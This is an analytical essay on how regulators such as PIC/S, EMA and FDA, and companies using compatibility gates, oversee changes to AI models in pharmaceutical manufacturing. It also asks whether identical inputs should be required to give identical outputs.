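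A change in how a company uses a system is easy to overlook when the software stays the same. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a tool that one company used to rate the risk of departures from procedure in medicine factories. The tool's training data came from a factory making sterile products, but the company also used it at a packaging site. It rated every event there as medium or low risk, including some that should have been high. Staff approved the ratings because each one looked plausible, and the pattern appeared only when reviewers compared several months of ratings by site. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

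### The proposal for compatibility gates

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a similar procedure for any company that depends on a hosted model. The company writes a "production contract", a list of measurable requirements. It then groups its test prompts by type of risk, runs each prompt several times, and compares each group's results with that group's threshold. In the paper's example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, produce valid JSON every time and have no security violations. If any group fails, a compatibility gate stops the update and starts a review, whatever the overall score.

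They tried the idea on 25 programming prompts with seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times by hand through Anthropic's web interface. The database and authentication tasks stayed stable across models, while the tasks that required JSON varied more. For example, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python on one task, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in an extra layer of data. A good average score could hide faults like these, so separate thresholds are a sensible response.

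The trial is weak evidence that the gates work. Chishti and colleagues report no failure rates for the groups, chose their thresholds by intuition, and did not test how often a gate would stop a harmful update or block a harmless one. Even 25 passes out of 25 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 11%, so their sample was too small to show that a limit of zero was met.

They may have observed a silent update. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suggest that the infrastructure had changed, but they also found that identical prompts could pass in one run and fail in another. If a prompt fails 10% of the time at random, six runs have about a 20% chance of producing three passes followed by at least one failure. A noise floor, which measures how much results vary when nothing has changed, is needed to distinguish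 a silent update from random variation.

A gate also cannot stop a provider from changing the model behind an alias. By the time the company's tests fail, the new model has already been answering customers' requests, and the gate can only switch the company's system to a fallback. If the company itself decides when to move from one pinned version or set of weights to another, the gate can block a model that fails the tests before it reaches customers.

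### What regulators require

The strictest position comes from medicines manufacturing. PIC/S's draft Annex 22, published in July 2025, allows only static, deterministic AI models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A static model does not learn during use, and a deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input. The draft explicitly excludes generative AI and language models from critical applications. In less critical work, a company may use them if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable.

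The draft's rules for operation resemble the retailer's change control. The company must document any change to the model, the system or the surrounding process, assess whether it calls for a retest, and fully justify any decision not to retest. It must also be able to detect unauthorised changes, and monitor the model's performance and whether new inputs still fall within the intended range.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) reopened the question of whether to exclude language models after a consultation in which respondents appeared to favour allowing them. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), it asked experts at a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 how Annex 22 could accommodate probabilistic models, whether some critical decisions should remain off limits to such models whatever the safeguards, and how a manufacturer can see changes made by a cloud supplier. EMA's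 inspectors plan to give the European Commission a final text by the end of 2026, according to ECA Academy's *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*. Pharmaceutical Online reported that on 4 November the annex was still a consultation draft, with about 1,300 comments to consider.

*FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (National Law Review, 2026) quotes an April 2026 warning letter in which the FDA, the US drug regulator, requires an authorised member of the drug manufacturer's quality unit to review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. Under that rule, a yes-or-no verdict could inform a decision but not trigger an action by itself.

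The FDA has a procedure for updates to AI in medical devices, the predetermined change control plan. In its application, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what results it will accept, and assesses the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application. This is close to agreeing the retest table and its limits with a regulator in advance. It suits a manufacturer that controls its own model much better than one that uses a hosted model, because the manufacturer can't describe a replacement that the provider has not yet announced.

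Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems in many fields to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. It also requires resilience to errors and faults, but not identical output. Under the current dates given in IntuitionLabs' *EMA AI Observatory 2025* (2026), the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The retailer's letter checker probably falls under neither annex.

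### Should identical input have to give identical output?

Determinism makes mistakes easier to investigate. If the system filed a recall letter by mistake, the retailer can run the letter again, get the same wrong verdict, and change one part at a time until the verdict changes. Monitoring is also simpler because verdicts don't vary between identical runs, so a changed verdict on a single sentinel proves that something in the system is different. A test needs only one run per letter and condition, and an inspector who repeats it can expect exactly the same results.

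But the requirement concerns repeated inputs, which are rare in live use because new letters almost always differ from old ones. A deterministic model can meet the requirement and still change its verdict because of a typing error. If typing errors change 5% of its verdicts, it serves the retailer worse than a model that gives different verdicts on repeat runs for 0.5% of letters and changes 1% of its verdicts when letters contain typing errors. Draft Annex 22 would exclude the second model and could admit the first.

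The draft requires the test data to cover all common and rare input variations within the intended use. But it suggests measures such as accuracy and sensitivity (the share of true "yes" cases that the model finds), so a company could follow the draft without counting flips.

Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, objects that the industry has never demanded identical results from everything it validates. Tests of a drug's potency on living cells naturally vary, and so do the people who run them, so companies measure the variation, set limits and keep monitoring. He thinks a harder problem is that a provider can change a hosted model without the manufacturer noticing. The test evidence may then describe a system that no longer exists. He proposes qualifying a particular person using a particular version of a system for a particular task, and reassessing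 the qualification when any of these changes.

The comparison with people is limited because a tired clerk misjudges some letters on some days, while a model update can change the verdicts on every letter of a certain kind at once. A reviewer may also miss the resulting errors, as seen at the packaging site. Drapeau acknowledges this difficulty and recommends testing whether reviewers can find planted errors, such as an invented reference, under realistic time pressure.

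Determinism is also a poor reason for excluding every language model. The draft presents the exclusion as following from its rules on static and deterministic models, but an open model with frozen weights, greedy decoding, fixed hardware and batch-invariant kernels can satisfy both. There are other reasons for caution that repeatable output would not remove. Drapeau points out that a company using someone else's model often cannot show that its test cases were absent from the training data, and that a high token probability does not mean a statement is true.

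A better rule for yes-or-no decisions would limit how often identical runs disagree and, separately, how often the decision flips when the input changes in specified ways. A deterministic system would meet the first limit automatically, but its owner would still have to test whether it meets the second.
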